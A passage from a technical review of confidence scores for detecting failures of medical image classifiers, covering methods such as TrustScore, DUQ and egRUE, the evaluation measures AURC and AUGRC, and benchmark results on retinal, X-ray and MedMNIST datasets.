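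The method needs no extra labels, but developers have to retrain the classifier for every payoff they try. Liu and colleagues tried payoffs in steps of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, training with a payoff below 6.3 could produce a model that put everything in reserve, so they first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). They needed this warm-up because their best payoff on this dataset was 2.2.

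*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a rule that accepts a prediction if the largest class output times the payoff exceeds the reserve, with no separate threshold. With a payoff of 1.5, the ideal two-class gambler accepts predictions with a probability above 0.8. Under this rule, the payoff would also determine how many patients the system refers.

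### A confidence branch that learns from hints

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare their method to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for each one. They add a branch to the classifier that takes the same features as the last layer and outputs a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, a low *c* mixes more of the correct answer into the prediction:

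$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y, \qquad L = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c$$

Here *y* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and λ sets the size of the penalty for hints. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.27. Without a hint (*c* = 1), the loss is 1.31. With *c* = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.635 and the total loss, including the penalty, falls to 0.80. If the probability had been 0.95, the same hint would have raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.37.

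The branch receives the features but not the label, so to keep the loss low it has to learn which images tend to have a low true class probability. This is close to what ConfidNet estimates. At test time the network receives no hints, and *c* is the confidence score.

The basic version did not train reliably, and DeVries and Taylor had to make three changes:

- The confidence often drifted to 1 for every image. They set a budget for the average hint penalty and adjusted the price after each training step to stay close to it. Budgets between 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images.
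- The network sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so they allowed hints on only half the images in each training step.
- When the network classified every training image correctly, the branch began to give low confidence to easy images. They cropped, flipped and partly masked the images so that some errors remained.

Like ConfidNet, the branch therefore needs enough errors during training, and it also requires retraining the classifier. DeVries and Taylor designed and tested it for detecting unfamiliar images, not for failure detection.

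### TrustScore: which class has the nearest training image?

TrustScore needs no errors and no retraining. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare a new image with the labelled training images by measuring distances, usually between their features:

$$\text{TrustScore} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest training image of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class}}$$

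Suppose the classifier predicts "no pneumothorax". If the nearest training film with a pneumothorax is at a distance of 3 and the nearest one without is at a distance of 2, the score is 3/2, or 1.5. If the distances are 2 and 4, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 means that the nearest training film has a different label from the one the classifier predicted.

A single mislabelled or unusual film could distort the ratio. To limit this, the method can first remove a fixed fraction of the images in each class, those furthest from their neighbours. This filter adds two settings, the fraction to remove and the number of neighbours to consider. Jiang and colleagues always used 10 neighbours and chose the fraction by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on one part of the training data and testing on another). On the larger image datasets, they skipped the filter and compressed the features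 to 20 numbers to save time. The hospital's system still has to store the training features and search them for every new patient.

TrustScore depends on the classes being well separated in feature space. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for large samples, assuming that whenever an image is clearly closer to one class than to another, the closer class is also more likely. Even then, a low score only shows that the prediction differs from that of the best possible classifier. If an image is so ambiguous that the best classifier would also get it wrong, TrustScore may not flag it.

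In Jiang and colleagues' tests, TrustScore clearly beat the classifier's own confidence on low-dimensional data, but the advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image features it helped little or not at all, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative. Corbière and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbor distances are less informative in high dimensions. Bernhardt and colleagues found TrustScore especially weak on images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where plots of the features showed poorly separated classes.

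### DUQ: distance to a class centre

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) builds distances into the classifier itself. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the softmax layer with one centre per class. The score for class *c* is

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

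where $f(x)$ is the list of features, $W_c$ is a learned set of weights for the class, $e_c$ is its centre and *n* is the number of coordinates in the centre. The length scale σ determines how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ at 0.1, an average squared distance of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and 0.04 gives 0.14. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence.

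Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to one, so an image far from every centre gets a low score for every class. Training pulls each image towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from the other centres, while each centre is updated as a running average of its class.

However, the network could still map a very unusual image to the same place as an ordinary one, a problem called feature collapse. DUQ counters this with a gradient penalty, which discourages the scores from reacting too little or too much to small changes in the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit they cannot fully explain why it works. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made DUQ much better at detecting unfamiliar images but reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

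This trade-off makes it harder to tune the strength of the penalty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, recommends cross-validation, but choosing by accuracy alone would favour a weak penalty or none. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the strength that best separated right from wrong predictions on validation images, which works only if the model misclassifies enough of those images. They chose σ by validation accuracy. Training took about five times as long as for an ordinary classifier, but classifying a new image took only 25% longer.

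DUQ also has to learn the task about as well as a softmax classifier, and sometimes it doesn't. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with another constraint. Bernhardt and colleagues had similar trouble with medical images. Their best DUQ model for breast ultrasound was 56% accurate, compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier. Losing that much accuracy to get a confidence score would leave the clinician with more errors to catch.

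### egRUE: a recent test on medical data

egRUE (Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate), published in August 2026, checks how well the classifier's features preserve the image. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, add a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the original image from those features. Since the decoder learns from the same training images as the classifier, it should do badly on images unlike them, where the classifier is also more likely to fail.

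An earlier version, RUE, simply adds up the rebuilding errors over all pixels. egRUE weights each pixel by its influence on the prediction:

$$U = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j-\hat{x}_j|$$

Here $x_j$ is the original pixel, $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt one, and the weights $w_j$ add up to one. The method sets the weights by measuring how strongly the output responds to each pixel, averaged over a sample of training images, so a badly rebuilt label in the corner of an X-ray should count for little if it doesn't affect the diagnosis. The confidence score is the negative of *U*.

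egRUE does not need misclassified examples, but it does need rebuilding errors to track prediction errors. Wang and colleagues prove that each error limits the other, but their proof assumes a network with linear, invertible layers. Real image classifiers are non-linear and discard much of the image.

They tested egRUE on two sets of health records, for lung and colorectal cancer, and two sets of images:

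- OCTMNIST contains cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes. The test set had 1,000 scans, plus 618 from another collection.
- BloodMNIST contains microscope images of blood cells in eight classes. The test set had 3,421 images, plus another 3,421 from an outside collection called Raabin.

The comparison included entropy, MC dropout, deep ensembles and several methods that learn a distribution over weights or predictions. On the retinal scans, a correct prediction had a better score than a wrong one 78.6% of the time with egRUE, 75.7% with a deep ensemble and 66.5% with MC dropout. On blood cells, egRUE reached 93.0%, and its error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.139, compared with 0.165 for the next best method, a Bayesian neural network.

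The added images make these results hard to interpret. egRUE separated the Raabin images from the BloodMNIST images almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997, compared with 0.657 for entropy). If the classifier made most of its errors on the Raabin images, egRUE could have scored well by separating the two sources. The combined results don't show how well it detects errors among images from a single source.

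The health records had no such mixture, and egRUE's advantage there was small. On colorectal cancer, egRUE and entropy both ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 81.2% of the time. On lung cancer, egRUE did so 83.5% of the time and entropy 81.4%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. The weighting also contributed little on the images. Removing it raised the average error rate among accepted cases only from 0.120 to 0.129 on the retinal scans and from 0.139 to 0.142 on the blood cells.

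Wang and colleagues also showed nine blood-cell predictions to five medical experts. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts still agreed with them in 12 of 30 answers after seeing the uncertainty score. The researchers then highlighted the parts of each image that contributed most to the uncertainty. This generally lowered the experts' confidence in wrong predictions that already had high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for silent failures, and in four answers the experts became more confident.

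## How failure detection is measured

A confidence score is good at detecting failures if it ranks wrong predictions below right ones. Researchers measure this in several ways, and which score performs best can depend on the measure they use.

Suppose a classifier reads 12 chest X-rays and gets 2 wrong. The table sorts its predictions by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Each row shows what happens if the system accepts that row's prediction and all those above it.

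| Position | MSP | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | Right | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.94 | Right | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | **Wrong** | 42% | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 0.90 | Right | 50% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 0.86 | Right | 58% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 0.81 | Right | 67% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
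| 9 | 0.77 | Right | 75% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.70 | Right | 83% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 11 | 0.62 | Right | 92% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.55 | **Wrong** | 100% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts. Selective risk is the share of accepted cases that the system gets wrong. Generalised risk is the share of all 12 cases that the system accepts but gets wrong.

### Measures of ranking

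Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if 12 predictions are ranked from most to least confident and only the 5th and 12th are wrong, the ten correct and two wrong predictions make 20 pairs. Four correct predictions rank above the first error and all ten rank above the second, so failure AUROC is 14/20, or 0.70. A confidence score that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

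In most medical papers, "AUROC" measures how well a classifier separates diseased from healthy patients. Jebeli and colleagues use it in that sense, so their AUROC figures don't show how well a confidence score detects errors.

Bernhardt and colleagues also report the share of errors missed at a 20% false-alarm rate, where a false alarm is a correct prediction that the system refers. In the table, a 20% rate means two false alarms. With the threshold τ at 0.77, the system refers the last three cases, two of them correct and one wrong. It misses one of the two errors, or 50%.

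Some studies, including the original work on ConfidNet, use the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. This area depends heavily on the classifier's error rate, since even a useless confidence score gets an area about equal to that rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that the area can increase either because detection improves or because the classifier gets worse. Jaeger and colleagues note that the area is typically highest at the start of training, when the network makes the most errors.

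### Why calibration error is the wrong measure

Unlike the measures above, which use only the order of the confidence scores, expected calibration error (ECE) uses their values. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models whose confidence scores put the predictions in the same order. They therefore had the same failure AUROC, 0.82, but their ECEs were 0.02 and 0.45. The second model's ECE was so high because its average confidence was 0.95, while both models were about 50% accurate.

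ECE and failure AUROC can rank two models in opposite orders. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two models that predict share prices. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is zero but its failure AUROC is only 0.5. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it always gives correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so its ECE is 0.4 and its failure AUROC is 1.

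Correcting calibration can change the ranking of predictions by confidence when there are more than two classes. Bernhardt and colleagues write that temperature scaling does not affect failure detection, but Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved failure AUROC on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Temperature scaling can change how images rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a three-class example shows. In one image, the top logit is 2 above the second, and the third is low enough to have almost no effect on the MSP. In another image, the top logit is 3.2 above both of the others. The MSPs are 0.88 and 0.92, so the second image ranks higher. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes the MSPs to 0.73 and 0.71, so the first image ranks higher.

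### Risk at a chosen coverage

A hospital will use one threshold, so it may want to know the risk at that threshold. Jebeli and colleagues report the selective risk at 90% coverage and the highest coverage at which the risk is no more than 5%.

For the 12 X-rays, 90% coverage means accepting 11 cases, rounding up as *ShiftGuard* does. One of the 11 is wrong, so the risk is 9.1%. To keep the risk within 5%, the system can accept only the first four cases, or 33% coverage. The error at position 5 raises the risk to 20%, and the risk never falls below 9.1% after that.

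No confidence score could raise accuracy above 9.1% at that coverage, because the classifier made only ten correct predictions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking this limit before comparing scores. If a classifier is right on a share *p* of all cases and the system accepts a share *c*, accuracy among the accepted cases cannot exceed *p*/*c*. A hospital that needs higher accuracy has to use a better classifier or have the system accept fewer cases.

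### Averaging the risk: AURC

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. If the cases are in descending order of confidence and $R_k$ is the error rate among the first *k*, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

For the X-rays, this is the average of the selective risk column, 0.092.

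Published values are not always comparable, because papers calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the curve, which would give 0.093 here. Without that division, the result would be 0.085. These differences shrink as the test set grows. The Pap smear study also warns that averaging the AURC of five separate test portions can give quite a different result from calculating it on their pooled predictions, because each portion has its own calibration.

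Tied scores also cause problems. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public implementation put tied cases in an arbitrary order, which added noise. In another, the risk dropped to zero after the last threshold, which favoured methods that gave many cases the same top score. *ShiftGuard* avoids the arbitrary ordering by using the expected risk over all possible orders of the tied cases.

### The objection to AURC

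Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC averages the wrong kind of risk. It averages selective risk, the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it. This is useful to a patient whose prediction has been accepted, but they would judge the whole system by generalised risk, the chance that any incoming patient will get a wrong prediction that nobody checks. The area under the generalised risk curve is called AUGRC.

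Two other scores for the same 12 predictions, B and C, illustrate the difference. Score A is the MSP from the first table. Scores B and C put the two errors at different positions.

| | Positions of the errors | Failure AUROC | Errors missed at 20% false alarms | Risk at 90% coverage | Coverage at 5% risk | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 5 and 12 | 0.70 | 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 0.092 | 0.056 |
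| Score B | 8 and 9 | 0.70 | 100% | 18.2% | 58% | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| Score C | 7 and 9 | 0.65 | 100% | 18.2% | 50% | 0.087 | 0.063 |

Scores A and B have the same failure AUROC and AUGRC, but B has a better AURC. C also has a better AURC than A, even though C ranks the errors worse overall.

This is because AURC gives so much weight to confident errors. An error near the top of the list makes up a large share of the few cases accepted so far. An error at position *r* adds

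$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=r}^{N}\frac{1}{t}$$

to AURC. In a test set of 9,000 images, the most confident error therefore counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. Under AUGRC, it counts twice as much.

The extra weight is sometimes appropriate. A single average can't show that the better score depends on what the hospital needs. A hospital that wants a risk of at most 5% could accept 58% of the X-rays with score B but only 33% with score A. If it wants to accept 90% of them, score A is better.

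A confident error can also come from a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers reserve with the entropy from MC dropout. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but MC dropout had the better AURC. Four of the 446 Deep Gamblers errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve, and the most confident errors of both methods were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Medical labels can be wrong too, so a few bad labels could determine which score appears better.

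### How far the rankings changed

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both AURC and AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings did not depend on a few images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers reserve moved from eighth to third.

But before the test sets were resampled, the confidence score that ranked best under AURC also ranked best, or tied for best, under AUGRC on all six datasets. On the only medical dataset, which contains images of lymph node tissue, none of the 13 scores changed rank.

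Part of the change in rankings also came from model selection, because training settings were selected separately for each measure. On BREEDS, a large set of everyday photographs, the entropy of a Deep Gamblers network ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC. When both measures were applied to the same trained networks, it ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC.

### What AUGRC consists of

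AUGRC can be calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. An error at position *r* raises the generalised risk by 1/*N* from that position to the end of the list. With straight lines between the points, it therefore adds

$$\frac{N-r+\tfrac12}{N^2}$$

to the area. Here *N* − *r* is the number of cases ranked below the error. If there are $n_c$ correct predictions and $n_w$ wrong ones, adding up the numerators for all the errors gives:

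- one for every pair in which a wrong prediction ranks above a correct one, or $(1-\text{failure AUROC})\,n_c n_w$ in total
- one for every pair of wrong predictions, or $n_w(n_w-1)/2$ in total
- one half for each wrong prediction, or $n_w/2$ in total.

The last two add up to $n_w^2/2$. Dividing everything by $N^2$ and writing acc for the accuracy, $n_c/N$, gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{failure AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

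For the 12 X-rays, an error ranks above a correct prediction in six pairs, and $n_w^2/2$ is 2. The total is 8, and 8/144 is 0.056, as in the table.

Traub and colleagues derive the same formula by integration, and it matches their measurements. Jaeger and colleagues reported an accuracy of 96.09% and a failure AUROC of 0.9287 for the MSP on photographs of house numbers. From these values, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.00344, which is what Traub and colleagues measured in the same benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the formula gives 0.00494, and Traub and colleagues measured 0.00493.

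AUGRC is half the probability that, for two cases drawn at random, either both predictions are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" in their description, but it must be there because AUGRC can't exceed 1/2.

The second term in the formula remains even when the score is perfect, because accepting every case means accepting every error. Only the first term depends on the score. If several scores use the same predictions, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and failure AUROC rank the scores in the same order. This applies to the MSP, entropy, TrustScore and ConfidNet when they all score the same classifier.

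### Should the classifier's accuracy count?

Ensembles, MC dropout, DUQ and Deep Gamblers change the predictions as well as the confidence, and the researchers disagree about what to measure for these methods.

Bernhardt and colleagues want to isolate the confidence score. They avoid risk-coverage curves because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so its curve is lower even if it is no better at recognising its errors. AUGRC has the same property. Suppose failure AUROC stays at 0.80 while accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.92:

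$$0.20\times0.90\times0.10+\tfrac12(0.10)^2=0.0230$$

$$0.20\times0.92\times0.08+\tfrac12(0.08)^2=0.0179$$

AUGRC falls by 22%, so the better classifier also appears better at detecting failures. If the predictions stayed the same, failure AUROC would have to rise from 0.80 to about 0.86 to produce the same improvement.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that evaluations of failure detection should include the classifier's accuracy, because what matters is how many errors go undetected. A method can reduce that number by preventing errors or by detecting them. Failure AUROC measures only detection, and a method can even score higher on it by making the classifier less accurate.

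Suppose a different training method causes the classifier to also misclassify the X-rays at positions 10 and 11, with the same confidence as before. Accuracy falls from 83% to 67%, but failure AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.88 because the new errors have low confidence and are easy to detect. AUGRC worsens from 0.056 to 0.083. If the hospital accepts 11 of the 12 predictions, three errors get through instead of one. With τ at 0.77, though, the system refers the same three cases as before and still lets only one error through. The number of additional errors that get through therefore depends on how many cases the hospital can review.

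Jaeger and colleagues report that ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than MC dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but MC dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower AURC on both datasets.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) had already objected to comparing failure AUROC between models. Each model makes its own errors, so each score is tested on a different set of errors, and one model's errors may be easier to detect than another's.

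Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and preferred failure AUROC to AURC because the classifiers differed so much in accuracy. For example, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But its accuracy on the accepted images did not reach 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so AURC would have led anyone who needed 95% accuracy to choose the wrong model.

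In their share-price example, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.025 for the model that is right 95% of the time and 0.18 for the one that is right 40% of the time. Lower AUGRC is better, but higher failure AUROC is better, so the failure AUROCs of 0.5 and 1 reverse the ranking. A hospital that accepted all of the first model's predictions on 100 cases would let 5 errors through. With the second model, it could avoid letting any through, but only by referring 60 cases for review. Neither measure includes the cost of reviewing those 60 cases or the harm from the 5 errors.

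Traub and colleagues support their case for AUGRC with five requirements, all of which it meets. They say a measure should reflect both accuracy and ranking, improve whenever either improves, treat ranking in an interpretable way, work with any confidence score, and allow for different kinds of error. But the dispute is about whether a measure should reflect accuracy, so meeting that requirement doesn't settle it.

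The simplest solution is to report accuracy and failure AUROC side by side. Readers can then calculate AUGRC and see whether an improvement came from fewer errors or better detection. Jaeger and colleagues object that this leaves readers to decide how much weight each number deserves. AUGRC sets the weights by treating all coverages as equally important, including ones that no hospital would use. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant.

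### What a fair comparison needs

Where possible, the scores should come from the same trained classifier. If a method needs its own training, the architecture and the rest of the training should stay the same.

Training with dropout changes a classifier even if dropout is turned off at test time. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout but used it at test time only for MC dropout. They point out that some earlier studies took the softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout. Any advantage for MC dropout in those studies could come from training with dropout rather than from the confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues instead used validation data to decide whether to train with dropout for each single-pass method. This gives each method a good chance to do well, but the methods may then be compared on different classifiers.

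Rounding can also put the MSP at a disadvantage. When a network is very confident, the computer may round many of its probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of one network's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits raised the MSP's failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, which is enough to change the result of a comparison. They recommend using 64 bits or temperature scaling before softmax.

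Retraining the same network from a different random start can give different results, so one run per method is not enough. Bernhardt and colleagues trained each classifier five times and built five ensembles, each from a different set of three of those five networks. Any two of these ensembles share at least one network, so their results probably vary less than those of fully independent ensembles would. Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs for the lymph node images because the results varied so much, but only two for BREEDS.

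The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. Jebeli and colleagues estimated it by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the test images, each with the same proportion of diseased eyes, and calculating intervals from the results. They compared methods on the same resamples, so an unusually hard set of images affected both. The intervals do not cover the variation between training runs, because measuring that requires training the network again.

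Failure detection estimates from small medical datasets are very uncertain. The breast ultrasound test set used by Bernhardt and colleagues has about 156 images, and the classifier gets about 40 of them wrong. If failure AUROC is 0.80, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88. Comparing two scores on the same images reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but a gap of one or two points could still easily be due to chance.

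## Comparisons on data like the training data

The easiest test for a confidence score uses new images from the same sources as the training images. The scanners, hospitals and patients stay much the same, so the score only has to detect the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Two broad medical benchmarks, from 2022 and 2026, included tests of this kind, and no score in either benchmark beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on every task.

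### Nine scores on six datasets

The study by Bernhardt and colleagues, published in October 2022, compared the softmax baseline with eight alternatives: DOCTOR, TrustScore, ConfidNet, DUQ, MC dropout, SWAG, the Laplace approximation and deep ensembles. It used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Test images | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Type of colon tissue | 9 | Over 5,000 | 83.8% accurate | 85.3% |
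| TissueMNIST | Type of kidney cell | 8 | Over 5,000 | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| OrganAMNIST | Organ on an abdominal CT slice | 11 | Over 5,000 | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound: normal, benign or malignant | 3 | About 156 | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| RSNA | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | 2 | About 5,340 | AUROC 0.871 | 0.877 |
| EyePACS | Sight-threatening diabetic eye disease | 2 | 42,670 | AUROC 0.899 | 0.918 |

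The AUROC figures for the last two datasets refer to separating diseased from healthy patients.

The images in the first three datasets are only 28 pixels wide. Bernhardt and colleagues included them because they have large test sets and researchers often develop new methods on images of that size. The other three datasets use images 224 or 512 pixels wide. Bernhardt and colleagues used ResNets, a standard design for image classification, with 18 layers for the MedMNIST sets and breast ultrasound and 50 layers for the two larger tasks, and trained each network five times. MC dropout used ten passes with 10% of the units switched off, and each ensemble had three networks.

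No score beat the softmax baseline on all six datasets, though some did better on individual datasets. Methods that needed more computation were no more consistent than those that needed less. Ensembles made the predictions more accurate on every dataset, as the table shows, but they were not consistently better at recognising the remaining errors. The result also held for two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, although those tests left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because of the computation needed to train them.

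PathMNIST already includes some distribution shift, because its training and test images come from different clinical centres. On the two-class tasks, the baseline was the probability of the predicted class, while DOCTOR ranks cases in the same order as the MSP, so any gap between them comes from how each computes confidence from the same softmax output.

### Better than chance, but many errors missed

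Bernhardt and colleagues found that failure AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one, exceeded 0.75 on every dataset. But the share of errors missed at a 20% false-alarm rate was still very high on most datasets.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. With a failure AUROC of 0.75, a hospital that referred 20% of the correct predictions would still miss about 45% of the errors. At 0.85 it would miss about 27%, and at 0.90 about 17%. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, but the example shows how good a ranking has to be before a clinician can rely on it to catch most errors.

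### When the nearest neighbours mislead

TrustScore did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than the baseline on the kidney cell and pneumonia X-ray datasets, where the classes overlapped more in two-dimensional plots of the networks' features.

Overlap between classes is a problem for TrustScore because it divides an image's distance to the nearest training image of another class by its distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. If the classes are well separated, those distances might be 6 and 2, for a score of 3. If the classes are mixed together, almost every image has close neighbours of both kinds. The distances might be 2.1 and 2.0 for one image and 2.0 and 2.1 for another, giving scores of 1.05 and 0.95, so which image ranks higher depends on which individual training images happen to be nearby.

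The softmax output does not depend on single neighbours in this way, because the last layer combines all the features and training can give almost no weight to those that are uninformative about the class. An ordinary distance includes them all. This explanation fits the plots, but the evidence is a correlation across six datasets, and a two-dimensional plot can make classes look more mixed than they are in the full feature space.

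### An earlier result that favoured MC dropout

An earlier benchmark on EyePACS, one of the six datasets, had a more encouraging result. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022; first presented at a workshop in 2021) compared an ordinary network with MC dropout, deep ensembles and four kinds of variational inference, in which a network learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.

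All the networks were 50-layer ResNets. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 combinations of training settings for each method and task, and averaged the results over six runs. The ensembles had three members, and the methods that draw random weights used five draws per network. Every method ranked cases by total entropy, which for the ordinary network gives the same order as the MSP.

The table shows accuracy on all the test images and on the half that each method was most confident about. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows the share of all errors that were in that half.

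| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, accepted half | Errors in the accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 18% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 14% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 14% |
| Function-space variational inference | 89.8% | 96.4% | 18% |
| Rank-1 variational inference | 87.7% | 95.3% | 19% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 19% |
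| Radial variational inference | 74.2% | 81.8% | 35% |

MC dropout was the best single-network method, and an ensemble of MC dropout networks did even better, at 97.8% on the accepted half. Three of the four kinds of variational inference, another Bayesian method, did worse than the ordinary network. Radial variational inference was less accurate than calling every eye free of sight-threatening disease, which would have been right for 80.8% of the images.

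MC dropout did better than the ordinary network both because it made fewer errors before any referral and because it ranked its errors lower in confidence. The error rate in the accepted half was 4.1% for the ordinary network and 2.6% for MC dropout. If MC dropout had left 18% of its errors in the accepted half, as the ordinary network did, its error rate there would have been about 3.3%. So roughly half of the improvement came from more accurate predictions and half from better ranking.

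### Why the two benchmarks differ

As Bernhardt and colleagues point out, Band and colleagues took their softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout. MC dropout's lead could therefore come partly from the difference in training.

The EyePACS results suggest that training mattered a great deal. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, the AUROC for detecting the disease was 0.874 for the ordinary network and 0.914 for MC dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues trained both networks with dropout on the same collection and got 0.899 for each. When both networks had been trained with dropout, leaving it on at test time made no visible difference to the predictions.

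Dropout training may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams also used different code and training settings, and Band and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer class. The missing test is to take their MC dropout network, switch dropout off and rank the cases by MSP. If that did as well as MC dropout, the benefit would come from the training, and a hospital could get the benefit without running the network several times per image.

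The studies also differ in scope: Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether a score performs best consistently across six datasets, whereas Band and colleagues tested one disease. MC dropout could be the better choice for diabetic eye disease without being consistently best across datasets. When Band and colleagues tested their networks on images from another country, MC dropout was no longer ahead.

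### Three retinal diseases and 242,000 images

In November 2026, Jebeli and colleagues published a benchmark covering diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration and glaucoma, with more than 242,000 photographs from 32 public datasets. It uses three vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. DINOv2 was pretrained on everyday images, and RETFound-Green on retinal photographs. The third model was trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples and is meant to improve calibration.

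Most of the photographs served as training data. Jebeli and colleagues tested only on images that the original publishers had marked as test images, and most of the collections have none. The test sets they list add up to at most about 6,070 images for diabetic retinopathy, 1,440 for macular degeneration and 850 for glaucoma. They set aside a fifth of these for another purpose, so the glaucoma results rest on fewer than 700 images.

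The test images are also not quite a random sample of the training sources. About 87% of the glaucoma photographs come from one collection, AIROGS, which supplies none of the test images. The collections used for testing also supply some training images, so the test is still closer to ordinary use than to use at a new hospital, but the test images match the training images less closely than in most of the 2022 datasets.

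The table gives the AURC (lower is better). "Spread" means the score is the standard deviation of the probabilities across passes, altered images or ensemble members.

| Disease | Model | MSP | MC dropout, spread | Augmentation, spread | Ensemble, spread | Ensemble, entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | DINOv2 | 0.126 | 0.128 | **0.052** | 0.154 | 0.142 |
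| | RETFound-Green | 0.162 | 0.152 | **0.072** | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| | Focal loss | **0.122** | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
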